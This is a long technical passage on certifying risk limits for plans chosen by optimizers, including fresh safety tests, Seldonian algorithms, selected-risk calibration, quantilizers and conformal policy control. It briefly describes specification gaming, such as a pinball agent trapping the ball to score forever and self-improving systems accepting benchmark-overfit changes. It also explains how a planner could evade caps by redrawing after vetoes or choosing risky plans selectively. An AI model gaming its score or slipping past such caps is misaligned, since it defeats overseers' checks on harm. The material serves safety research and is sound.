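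With better estimates, many of the rejected plans would pass. If the errors come only from sampling, sixteen times as much data reduces their standard deviation from 1 to 0.25. The simultaneous bound then passes 93 percent of plans in the safe population and 0.09 percent in the risky one. Collecting that much data on a hundred plans may be wasteful when only one will go ahead. A new test of the chosen plan alone needs a margin of 1.64 standard deviations instead of 3.29, as long as the planner does not choose again when the plan fails the test.

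## Testing the plans that were actually chosen

In a fresh test, a planner searches on one set of data and then tests its chosen plan on another. The lucky errors in the first set that helped the plan get chosen do not carry over to the second. New runs of the chosen plan are as informative as runs of a plan picked in advance, so an ordinary confidence bound for a single plan is valid however many plans the planner compared.

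### How many runs a fresh test needs

Suppose the limit is 0.1 percent, and a supervisor approves the chosen plan only if it completes N new runs without harm. A plan with true risk p passes with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For 95 percent confidence, a plan above the limit must pass at most 5 percent of the time, which requires

N ≥ ln(1/0.05) / 0.001 ≈ 3,000 runs.

A simultaneous bound for a hundred plans would take about 7,600 runs of each, or 760,000 in total. If the chosen plans are tested on fresh runs, the search can use much rougher estimates, because its errors cannot invalidate the test.

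A test this short rejects many acceptable plans. A plan with a true risk of 0.05 percent, half the limit, completes 3,000 runs without harm only 22 percent of the time. With 17,000 runs, the supervisor can allow up to ten harms at the same confidence, and this plan passes 76 percent of the time. To improve the chance of passing, a planner should therefore choose a plan with a risk well below the limit. A plan with a true risk of 0.01 percent passes the short test 74 percent of the time.

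The 95 percent is the chance that the test rejects a plan whose true risk is just above the limit, so the share of approved plans that meet the limit can be much lower. Suppose nine in ten of a planner's submitted plans have a true risk just above the limit, and the rest have a true risk of 0.01 percent. The short test passes 5 percent of the risky plans and 74 percent of the safe ones, so about 38 percent of the approved plans break the limit.

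### Testing again after a failure

When a plan fails its test, the planner will usually revise it and ask for another test. Even if every test uses new data, the planner is then choosing a plan by its test result, so the selection effect returns. The table shows how often at least one plan passes if every plan has a true risk just above the limit.

| Number of tests | Chance that at least one bad plan passes 3,000 runs | Runs per test that keep this chance at 5% |
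|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 20 | 64% | 6,000 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 7,600 |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 9,900 |

The last column divides the 5 percent error allowance equally among the tests, so with 20 tests each has a 0.25 percent chance of passing a bad plan. If the number of tests isn't known in advance, the supervisor can use the shrinking allowances described earlier for open-ended searches. The first test then takes about 3,700 runs and the twentieth about 9,000. Abandoned tests count too, so the supervisor needs to record every test.

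Fixing the order of the tests in advance can avoid the need to divide the allowance. Suppose a supervisor lists twenty plans from the most cautious to the most daring before seeing any test data, tests them in that order and stops at the first failure. The supervisor can approve a bad plan only if the first bad plan on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. Every test can therefore use the full allowance and 3,000 runs. If the order is wrong, the supervisor may stop too early, but the guarantee still holds.

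Hou, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems*, used this method for a system that answers technical questions. A small language model answers the questions it seems likely to get right, a larger one answers some of the others, and a human expert answers the rest. Two thresholds control when the system passes a question on. Hou and colleagues wanted the cheapest combination of thresholds for which, with 95 percent confidence, at most 30 percent of answers would differ from the expert's. They had 100 questions for checking 500 combinations. Choosing by the raw error rates did not meet the requirement. Dividing the allowed 5 percent chance of failure by 500 did, but a combination could then pass with at most 8 wrong answers in 100. Arranging the combinations in five ordered sequences let them divide by only five, which raised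 the limit to 14 wrong answers, and the resulting system met the requirement at a lower cost.

### Reusing the same test data

Collecting new data for every test can be expensive, so people often reuse a test set. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, study AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that do better on a fixed benchmark. They identify three reasons why such a system accepts changes that do not help. It picks the best of several candidates in each round, it repeats this over many rounds, and its later candidates adapt to the benchmark using information from earlier results. Dividing the allowance by the number of tests accounts for only the first two.

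Their method, REUSE, gives the system no scores, only the decision about which candidate, if any, it has accepted. New candidates can then depend on the test data only through the list of earlier decisions. For any particular list, the next candidates are fixed without reference to the test data, so an ordinary test of them is valid. REUSE therefore divides the error allowance among all the lists that could have occurred. With K candidates in each round and p acceptances in the first t − 1 rounds, their number is

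(t − 1 choose p) · Kᵖ.

For eight candidates per round and three acceptances before round 200, this is about 660 million.

Testing is much easier if the planner stops at the first plan that passes. Every earlier result must then have been a failure, so the planner can reuse the same test scenarios with no extra runs beyond those needed to divide the allowed chance of error among the tests. This works only if the planner learns nothing from a failed test except that the plan failed. If each failure also came with one of ten possible scores, there would be a billion possible sets of results after nine failures, and covering them all would add about 21,000 runs to a test for a limit of 0.1 percent.

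In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a small language model proposed changes to a program that classifies types of forest cover. Each run had 200 rounds of up to eight proposals, all tested on the same 2,000 examples. When the system kept the change with the best score, it accepted roughly 390 changes over 30 runs, and 75 of them brought no improvement on separate data. REUSE accepted about 96 changes, all of them improvements. A simpler correction, which divided the allowance among all 1,600 possible comparisons but ignored the reuse of test examples, also accepted no false improvements. The experiment therefore supports dividing the allowance, but does not show that the extra correction for reuse was necessary.

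### Lowering the standard after a failure

When a test fails, it is better to relax the risk limit than to lower the confidence level, because a pass under the looser limit is still valid evidence for a weaker claim. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) describes what happens when the confidence level is lowered in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from recorded behaviour. The method selects the safer part of the records and certifies the selection on held-out data. If no selection passes, the same test can be rerun at 50 percent confidence. Compared with a more cautious fallback, this raised the average harm score of the resulting policy in five of nine tasks. In the Hopper task the score rose from 3.4 to 43.8, which made a safe policy unsafe, although in Swimmer it fell from 58.9 to 18.0 and the policy became safe.

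A similar problem can arise when a planner repeats the whole procedure. In *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) find the best plan that meets a limit in one sample, then use a second sample to calculate an upper bound for that plan. As they explain, the first sample cannot supply the bound because it was used to choose the plan. But they suggest drawing new samples and solving again until the bound is within the limit. They expect the bound to be centred on the limit, so a few repetitions will often produce a bound within the limit by luck. Their guarantee does not account for these repetitions. Their other suggestion, setting a stricter limit during the search, is safer because it changes the plan rather than relying on a favourable sample.

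### Seldonian algorithms

Some learning algorithms have a fresh test built in. Stanford News (2019) traces the name "Seldonian algorithm" to Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user specifies a measure g of unwanted behaviour, which is positive when behaviour is unacceptable, and a permitted failure probability δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

P(g(solution returned) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

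where the probability is over the data sets it might have received. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes this as a constraint on the algorithm instead of the solution. A user can set several constraints, each with its own confidence level. Two constraints that each hold with 95 percent confidence may hold together with only 90 percent, so a user who needs both at once should combine them into one.

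In the simplest version, described in UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, the algorithm splits its data into candidate data and safety data, uses the candidate data to choose one solution, and tests that solution on the safety data. If the solution fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The example code in UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 40 percent of the data as candidate data and 60 percent as safety data. *Safety Test* calls this split arbitrary and the best split an open question. More candidate data helps the algorithm find a good solution, while more safety data makes a good solution more likely to pass.

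UMass Amherst reported on early demonstrations of Seldonian algorithms. One algorithm predicted the grades of 43,000 students in Brazil while avoiding several types of gender bias, and another adjusted the controller of an insulin pump. The researchers were not ready to test the insulin algorithm on real people, according to Stanford News.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the idea to language models. They train one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. They then train the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. During this search they use a deliberately pessimistic estimate of harm, partly because the search makes estimates look too good and partly so that the result is likely to pass the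 test. The safety test calculates an upper bound on average harm from held-out prompts:

bound = average + t · (standard deviation) / √m,

where m is the number of prompts and t, from Student's t-distribution, depends on the confidence level.

The guarantee holds because the algorithm can return an unsafe model only if the bound is within the limit while the true average is above it. In that case the bound is below the true average, which happens with probability at most δ.

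Thirty trials tested the guarantee on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with δ set at 10 percent. None of the returned models was unsafe. If the trials were independent, this result would put the failure rate below about 9.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, which barely supports the guarantee. But the trials resampled the same data, so they were not independent. All 30 candidates also passed the safety test, so the safe results in this experiment came from the pessimistic search rather than from the test rejecting unsafe models.

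The test also relies on the learned harm score. If that score rates a dangerous response as harmless, both the safety test and the later evaluation will miss it. As a partial outside check, Chittepu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare their model's responses to 100 prompts with those of a model trained without the safety test. GPT-4 judged their model's response more harmless 46 percent of the time and the other model's 29 percent, with ties in the rest.

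The formula with Student's t is unsuitable for rare harms. If a plan causes no harm in its test runs, the standard deviation is zero and so is the upper bound, however few runs there were. A plan with a true risk of 0.5 percent causes no harm in 100 runs about 61 percent of the time, and it would then pass any limit. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality, the formula behind Kim and Jang's slack, as an alternative. But certifying a limit of 0.1 percent with it would take about 1.5 million harmless runs.

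### Validation for chance constraints

A chance constraint is a limit on the probability that a plan fails. Researchers usually add a safety margin that holds for every possible plan, but Lam and Qian (2019), in *Validating Optimization with Uncertain Constraints*, argue that this is wasteful. A typical method has one setting that controls how cautious it is, and for given data each value of the setting produces one plan. The planner can only return a plan on this one-dimensional path, so the margin doesn't need to cover any others.

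The procedure splits the data in two. The planner uses one half to calculate the best plan for each of, say, 50 values of the setting. It uses the other half to estimate how often each plan fails, adds a margin to each estimate, and returns the plan with the best objective value among those still within the limit. The margin has to cover only 50 plans, however many variables each plan has. It can also be smaller than a union bound would require, because neighbouring plans tend to fail in the same situations, which makes their estimation errors similar.

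Lam and Qian show that, under further conditions, the margin for a single plan is enough, because with a lot of data the planner's choice settles on a small part of the path where the plans are nearly identical and have nearly the same error. They tested this on a problem with ten variables, a 10 percent limit on the failure probability and a 95 percent confidence requirement. The returned plan met the limit in 97.5 percent of 1,000 repetitions with 200 observations in total, and in 98.8 percent with 500. It also had a better objective value than the plan from a standard safety-margin method, even though they gave that method the true mean and covariance.

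This result does not extend to a planner that submits a hundred unrelated plans, because their errors do not move together.

### What new simulations cannot correct

A fresh test in the same world model does not correct the model's structural error. The earlier plan, which has a true risk of 0.5 percent but a risk of only 0.05 percent in the world model, passes the test of 17,000 simulated runs 76 percent of the time. In 3,000 real trials, it would cause about 15 harms and have less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

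Real trials are often too dangerous, because they could cause the harm that the limit is meant to prevent. Three thousand real trials of a plan exactly at the limit would cause three harms on average. The alternative is to test the plan in a more accurate model that was not used in the search, such as a detailed physical simulator, though the result is only as accurate as that model.

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, turn this into a rule for design work. A learned model may propose candidates and even train on its own predictions, but every certified conclusion must rest on true evaluations, meaning experiments or whatever calculation counts as the reference. They prove that the certificates then remain valid even if someone built the model to mislead, although a bad model wastes evaluations. They also construct a procedure that counts the model's predictions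 as measurements and always certifies the wrong one of two candidates, without a single true evaluation.

In a recent example from materials science, an automated laboratory guided by a model's rankings reported dozens of new compounds. Independent researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the compounds were misidentified or already known.

True evaluations also have to be done on the candidates the planner chooses. Suppose the model badly overrates one candidate in 10,000, and a planner picks the highest-rated of 1,000. If an overrated candidate always gets the highest rating, the chosen one is overrated about 10 percent of the time. Showing that this rate is at most 1 percent by checking random candidates means showing that at most about one in 100,000 is overrated, which takes 300,000 evaluations without finding one. Ma and Zhao recommend repeating the whole selection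 many times and evaluating only the winners. About 300 winners with no overrated candidate among them are enough to show that the rate is at most 1 percent.

They also prove that showing the planner did not miss a better candidate is much harder. Any method of checking this needs a number of evaluations at least proportional to the number of candidates searched. For a risk limit, the supervisor only needs to know that the chosen plan is safe, so the easier check is enough.

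Test conditions must also resemble the conditions of use. Hou and colleagues show how to correct for a known difference between the two. If the probability of any event differs by at most d between test and use, one can subtract d from the limit and test against the stricter value. This works for a limit of 30 percent and a d of 5 percentage points. For a limit of 0.1 percent, d would have to be less than 0.1 percentage points, which would be hard to establish.

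### Why coverage of random designs is not enough

A company that has to find a new plan every day, as prices change, may not have time to test each one, so it would rather test its planning method once. The usual way is conformal prediction, which checks a learned constraint against the truth on a random sample and sets a margin large enough to cover the error in a stated share of cases, such as 90 percent. This kind of margin barely reduced violations in the reactor, chemical plant and water network studied by Thind and colleagues. In 6 of their 15 runs, it produced slightly more violations than no margin.

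In their small example with designs (u, v), the share of unsafe choices could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so no formula can turn coverage into a bound on selected risk. The result is the same if the learned constraint is replaced with the best-fitting constraint that ignores u. The errors of that constraint average zero, so the problem can arise even when a constraint is not too lenient on average.

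Statisticians often reweight unrepresentative samples. If young patients make up 10 percent of a sample but 50 percent of future patients, each young patient in the sample counts five times. The weight is a likelihood ratio, how common a case will be in future divided by how common it is in the sample. An earlier method applies such weights to designs that a model helped to select.

Reweighting fails when the learned constraint stops the planner from going further. The chosen designs then lie exactly on the boundary of the permitted region. The boundary has no width, so a random design lands on it with probability zero. In the small example with a margin of 0.9, every planner chooses either (0, 0.1) or (1, 0.1), and no random sample will contain either point. The likelihood ratio does not exist because it would require dividing by zero. Thind and colleagues prove this for any margin set from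 a random sample when the model's errors have a continuous distribution. Reweighting fails even if only some of the chosen designs lie on the boundary, and about two thirds did for the reactor and the plant.

Testing random designs very near the boundary is no substitute for testing the chosen ones, because the margin usually covered the random designs better. Raising the coverage level did not reliably help either. The reactor tests compared a margin for 99 percent coverage with one for 90 percent. When the learned constraint was a formula, the larger margin covered all the chosen designs, but their objective values were 20 to 26 percent worse. When the constraint was a neural network, the larger margin still covered only 76 to 96 percent of the chosen designs.

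### A certificate for the planner's choices

Selected-risk calibration, the method that Thind and colleagues propose, tests the designs an optimizer returns for many different cost functions. Each cost function stands for a decision that the company might face, and a slower simulator determines whether the returned design really meets the constraint. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take five shapes of margin, ranging from a constant one to one proportional to the learned constraint's estimated error at each design. Using 100 random cost functions, adjust the size of each margin until all five sacrifice the same amount of objective value.
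2. Draw 300 new cost functions, check the designs returned under each margin in the simulator, and keep the margin with the fewest violations.
3. Fix that margin, draw another 300 cost functions, and count the violations among the returned designs.
4. Certify the margin if there are at most 19 violations.

The threshold of 19 comes from a target of 12 percent for selected risk. Thind and colleagues tested 40 margins, from eight reactor runs with three levels of sacrifice each and eight plant runs with two. To keep the chance of any false certificate at 5 percent, they divided that 5 percent equally among the margins, allowing each 0.125 percent. A margin with a selected risk of 12 percent produces an average of 36 violations in 300, and its chance of producing 19 or fewer is below 0.125 percent. The chance of 20 or fewer is above that limit. If they had tested only one margin, they could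 have allowed 26 violations.

Choosing among the five shapes requires no further correction, because that choice used different cost functions from the test. The 40 margins shared some test cost functions, but the union bound is still valid in that case.

Thind and colleagues certified 28 of the 40 margins. They then tested 30 of the 40 on 200 new cost functions each. The 22 certified margins in this group had violation rates of at most 5 percent, while the 8 rejected ones had rates between 13 and 20 percent. When they repeated the certification of all 40 on new cost functions, the decision changed for only one margin, which had 18 violations the first time and 28 the second.

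The separation was this clean partly because most of the margins had selected risks far from the target. A margin with a selected risk of 8 percent would meet the target comfortably, but it would have 19 or fewer violations only about 17 percent of the time.

Because a certificate does not improve the margin, Thind and colleagues also looked for a better one. They fitted a correction to the errors at designs that the optimizer had returned or that lay near the boundary, and compared it with existing methods at equal sacrifice. The correction had as few or fewer violations in 57 of 62 comparisons. At the largest sacrifice, 7 percent of its chosen reactor designs violated the constraint, compared with 33 percent for a published method that scales the margin with estimated error. Retraining the published method on the same additional designs reduced its rate to 12 percent, so much of the gain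 for the reactor came from training on those designs. For the chemical plant, the rates were 8 percent for the correction, 34 percent for the published method and 23 percent after retraining. For the water network, where the learned constraint was already very accurate, some simpler methods did slightly better than the correction.

Certification uses many evaluations of the true constraint. One level of sacrifice took 1,800 of them, 1,500 to compare the five shapes and 300 for the certificate. Those evaluations could instead have gone into improving the learned constraint. Stricter targets require more evaluations. With 40 margins, certifying a selected risk of 0.1 percent would require testing about 6,700 cost functions and finding no violations.

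The certificate also depends on the assumed distribution of cost functions. Thind and colleagues drew theirs in equal numbers from five families, and they acknowledge that this mix may not resemble the decisions in a real application. A selected risk of 12 percent over all five families could mean 60 percent in one family and zero in the other four. If a company's decisions came mostly from that family, most of its designs could be unsafe even though the certificate was correct. A different optimizer, or the same one with a different number of starting points, can return different designs, so it needs a new certificate.

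## Limiting how far the choice departs from a safe policy

A supervisor can also control risk without measuring it for any new plan, by limiting how strongly the planner may favour one plan over another. This requires a reference policy, meaning a way of choosing plans that rarely does harm, such as the way experienced engineers have chosen them for years. The reference policy chooses each plan x with some probability r(x). The planner also chooses at random, with its own probabilities n(x), and the supervisor requires that no plan become more than k times as likely as under the reference policy:

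n(x) ≤ k·r(x) for every plan x.

The planner's probability of harm is then at most k times the reference policy's. If p(x) is the true risk of plan x and the sums run over all plans, the proof takes one line:

Σ n(x)·p(x) ≤ Σ k·r(x)·p(x) = k·Σ r(x)·p(x).

If the reference policy does harm 0.01 percent of the time and the limit is 0.1 percent, the supervisor can allow k = 10. This rule doesn't use risk estimates for individual plans, so a search has no such estimates to exploit.

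The bound also holds for a planner that can identify dangerous plans. In the earlier example, 5 percent of plans had a true risk of 10 percent and the rest had 0.1 percent. With k = 1.6, the informed planner could choose a dangerous plan at most 8 percent of the time, which keeps the average risk below 0.9 percent instead of 9.9 percent. But the cap has to apply to the planner's choice probabilities given all its information. A cap on long-run frequencies would allow the planner to choose a plan as often overall as the reference policy does, but only on days when the plan is dangerous.

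The supervisor still has to measure the reference policy's rate of harm. Showing with 95 percent confidence that this rate is at most 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 runs without harm, ten times as many as testing one new plan against a limit of 0.1 percent. However, records of real use may already provide those runs, and they don't contain a simulator's structural error.

### Quantilizers

To get the highest expected reward under the cap, a planner should give the plan with the highest reward its maximum probability, k·r(x), then do the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This is equivalent to ranking the reference policy's choices by reward and choosing at random from the top fraction, q = 1/k. Jessica Taylor proposed this method in a 2016 workshop paper and called such a planner a quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence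 Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system that lowers cancer rates by making another fatal disease more common. If the reference policy imitates people, who would almost never do this, a quantilizer will rarely do it either.

The table assumes that rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution and that its rate of harm is 0.01 percent.

| Share q | Cap k | Average reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's | Highest possible rate of harm |
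|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10 | 1.75 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 2.67 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.37 | 10% |

Most of the gain in reward comes while the cap is still low. Raising the cap from 10 to 100 adds less than one standard deviation of reward but allows ten times as much harm.

A planner could instead draw N plans from the reference policy and pick the best. It can pick a plan only if that plan is among the N draws, so each plan is at most N times as likely to be chosen as under the reference policy. With ten draws, the average reward is 1.54 standard deviations above the reference policy's, compared with 1.75 for a quantilizer with the same tenfold cap.

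*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that quantilizers offer the best possible guarantee when people know only the average hidden cost of the reference policy. The proof considers the worst case, in which the cost falls on the plans the planner favours most. It also requires a ceiling on how much better than expected a plan can turn out. Harm meets this condition because its probability cannot be below zero. Without a ceiling, large hidden benefits could offset large hidden costs in the reference policy's average, and only exact imitation of that policy would have a guarantee.

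Many learning methods add an imitation bonus to the reward and choose the action with the highest total. Carey points out that this does not cap the loss, because the method may pick a single action that the demonstrators would almost never take.

Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games in which the program's score differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, a program could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer wanted to avoid. The quantilizers were neural networks that imitated the highest-scoring recordings of human play. In all three games they did better on the designer's true measure than programs trained to maximize the score. But a quantilizer clearly beat imitation of all the recordings in only one game, which involved a hopping robot. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.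 The networks only approximated true quantilizers, so these results do not contradict the theorem, but they show that the gain over imitation can disappear in practice.

### Why a cap on each step is too weak

According to MIRI, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Long plans are difficult partly because caps on separate steps multiply. Suppose an accident happens only if three safeguards are off at once, and the reference policy independently switches each one off 1 percent of the time. Accidents then happen once in a million runs. A planner with a cap of 10 on each step can switch each safeguard off 10 percent of the time, which would make accidents a thousand times as frequent.

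A cap of k on each of m steps allows a whole sequence to become up to kᵐ times as likely. Limiting that ratio to 10 over a hundred steps would require a cap of about 1.02 on each step. The supervisor should therefore calculate the ratio for the whole plan, even if the planner chooses it step by step.

### Using the safe policy's records

The one-line proof must hold even if the planner favours exactly the plans that cause the reference policy's harm. If the supervisor knows only that the reference policy meets the limit, the proof allows no departure from it. *Conformal Policy Control* uses records of the safe policy's actions to determine how far the planner can depart from that policy.

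The method starts with a safe policy and an untested policy optimized for high reward. For each action, it takes the smaller of the action's probability under the optimized policy and β times its probability under the safe policy. The combined policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to these values. As β increases from near zero, the combined policy changes from the safe policy to the optimized one.

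Suppose the safe policy chooses between two actions, A and B, and picks B 10 percent of the time, while the optimized policy picks B 90 percent of the time. With β = 1, the smaller number is 0.1 for both actions, so the combined policy picks each half the time. B is then five times as likely as under the safe policy, even though β is only 1. The effective cap k is β divided by the sum of the smaller numbers, so here k = 1/0.2 = 5.

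The method next estimates each combined policy's risk from calibration data, which are records of the safe policy's actions that were not used to train the optimized policy. Suppose 90 records are of A, with no violations, and 10 are of B, with two violations among them. For the policy that picks B half the time, each record of B has a weight of 5 and each record of A has a weight of 5/9, so the estimated risk is 10 percent. To allow for the unknown outcome of the next action, the method adds an imaginary record with the largest possible weight and the worst possible outcome, which raises the estimate to 14.3 percent.

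The method tries increasing values of β, stops at the first one whose estimate exceeds the limit, and returns the value before it. With a limit of 10 percent, the resulting policy picks B about 34 percent of the time. If both violations had come from A instead, the search would have continued to the optimized policy. The one-line proof would allow B 50 percent of the time in both cases, because it uses only the safe policy's overall risk, assumed here to be 2 percent.

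The program chooses each action by rejection sampling. It draws an action from the optimized policy and keeps it with probability β times the action's probability under the safe policy divided by its probability under the optimized policy, capped at 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. With β = 1 in the example, it always keeps A but keeps B only one time in nine, so it ends up choosing each half the time. The optimized policy needs no retraining, and the same two policies can be used with different limits.

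### Why the search starts at the safe end

Estimating the risk of every combined policy and choosing the most aggressive one that passes would bring back the optimizer's curse. Suppose seven policies, in order from safe to aggressive, have estimated risks of 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 9.5 and 18 percent, and the limit is 10 percent. The sixth is the most aggressive one that passes, but the estimates on either side of it are well above the limit, so its low estimate is probably luck. Such luck is more common among aggressive policies, because their estimates can depend on a few records with large weights. A search that starts with the safest policy stops at the fourth, which is the first to exceed the limit, and returns the third, so the sixth policy's estimate has no effect.

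Searching in this order does not remove all the bias. Neighbouring policies have similar errors, so a run of low estimates can still carry the search too far. *Conformal Policy Control* gives an example, for a related procedure, in which a search from the safe end produces an average loss 1.5 times the target. The guarantee therefore includes an extra term. If L is the limit, below one half, and each action either does harm or does not, then

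average risk ≤ L + (1 − L)·ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration record is replaced with another. If ε is 1 percent, a limit of 20 percent guarantees an average risk of at most 20.8 percent, which is close to the target. With a limit of 0.1 percent, the same ε gives 1.1 percent, eleven times the limit.

The imaginary record also matters more under strict limits. Suppose a policy makes some action ten times as likely as the safe policy does, and none of the real records contains a violation. The imaginary record alone still pushes the estimate above 0.1 percent unless there are at least about 10,000 real records.

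The guarantee assumes that the safe policy really meets the limit, that the distribution of situations the policy faces doesn't change, and that the program can calculate the probability of each action under both policies. It also requires exact weights, which take too long to compute after several rounds, so the researchers approximated them. The combined policy avoids the failure that reweighting has at the boundary of a learned constraint, because it takes only actions that the safe policy could take.

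Unlike a Seldonian algorithm, this method can make an unsafe policy usable by moving it toward the safe one. But its guarantee is weaker, because it covers only the average risk over all possible calibration sets, and the risk can exceed the limit for some of them.

### Experiments with questions, data and sequences

The medical experiment in *Conformal Policy Control* tested the search order but not the cap on a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered questions from a collection of medical benchmarks, and GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. The method deleted claims below a confidence threshold to keep the share of false claims among the rest under a target. A stricter threshold can raise that share if it removes mostly true claims, so the standard conformal method has no guarantee here. The new method met targets from 0.5 to 10 percent on average over 25 random splits of the data.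 It also kept at least as many true claims as two methods that were more cautious, and often many more.

The active-learning experiment did limit a policy, in this case a program that chose which records to learn from and preferred those it was most uncertain about. The researchers designed an artificial constraint that records with unusual combinations of features were likely to violate, and set a limit of 20 percent on violations. They used data on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending, started with 48 records and ran ten more rounds of selection. The method kept violations at the limit while prediction error fell, and in some cases the error was lower than without the limit. However, the researchers also gave the violating records noisier labels, so avoiding them had a built-in advantage.

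For biomolecular design, the researchers used artificial test functions that imitate the search for better molecules. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, many of which broke the rules for a feasible sequence. The infeasible share soon rose above 80 percent without the method, but the researchers could use the method to control that share by setting the limit. Limits above 60 percent gave slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the program wasted fewer evaluations.

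Limits that loose have little to do with preventing serious harm. The gain in performance also depends on how a violation affects the planner's reward. Avoiding an infeasible sequence helps the search because the sequence earns no reward, but a dangerous shortcut may earn a high reward, and limiting it would then reduce performance.

The researchers also compared the method with a standard optimizer for problems with unknown constraints, on a two-dimensional test problem with a limit of 40 percent. The standard optimizer exceeded the limit at all three settings they tried. Their method stayed well below the limit and achieved similar or slightly higher rewards.

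### What the reference policy has to supply

All these methods need a reference policy with a known rate of harm, which may not exist for a new kind of plan. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as a natural way to build a quantilizer, but expresses doubt that quantilizing adds much safety. If the model imitates people, the relevant rate of harm is the model's, not the people's. Suppose 0.01 percent of people's plans do harm, but the model garbles one plan in a hundred and a tenth of the garbled plans do harm. The model's rate is then about 0.11 percent, which exceeds a limit of 0.1 percent even before any optimization.

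A cap also rules out plans that the reference policy never tries, however good they are, and keeps very rare ones rare. With k = 10, a plan that the reference policy chooses once in a million times can be chosen at most once in 100,000. The supervisor can add random new plans to the reference policy, but their harm then counts toward that policy's harm rate, as the harm from the garbled plans did.

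The rate of harm can also change. If new conditions raise the reference policy's rate from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, a planner with a cap of 10 may do harm 1 percent of the time. *Conformal Policy Control* recommends monitoring for such changes and recalibrating after them, but when harm is rare, it may take many more runs to detect a change.

Finally, the cap limits only the average over the plans that the planner might draw. If the reference policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a plan that is certain to do harm, a cap of 10 lets the planner choose it with a chance of 1 in 1,000. A supervisor can inspect each plan after the draw and veto it, but drawing again after a veto loosens the cap. If the supervisor rejects half of all draws, the remaining plans can become up to 20 times as likely as under the reference policy. Doing nothing after a veto keeps the cap at 10, provided that doing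 nothing is safe. Letting the planner draw ten plans and keep its favourite also loosens the cap, to as much as 100.
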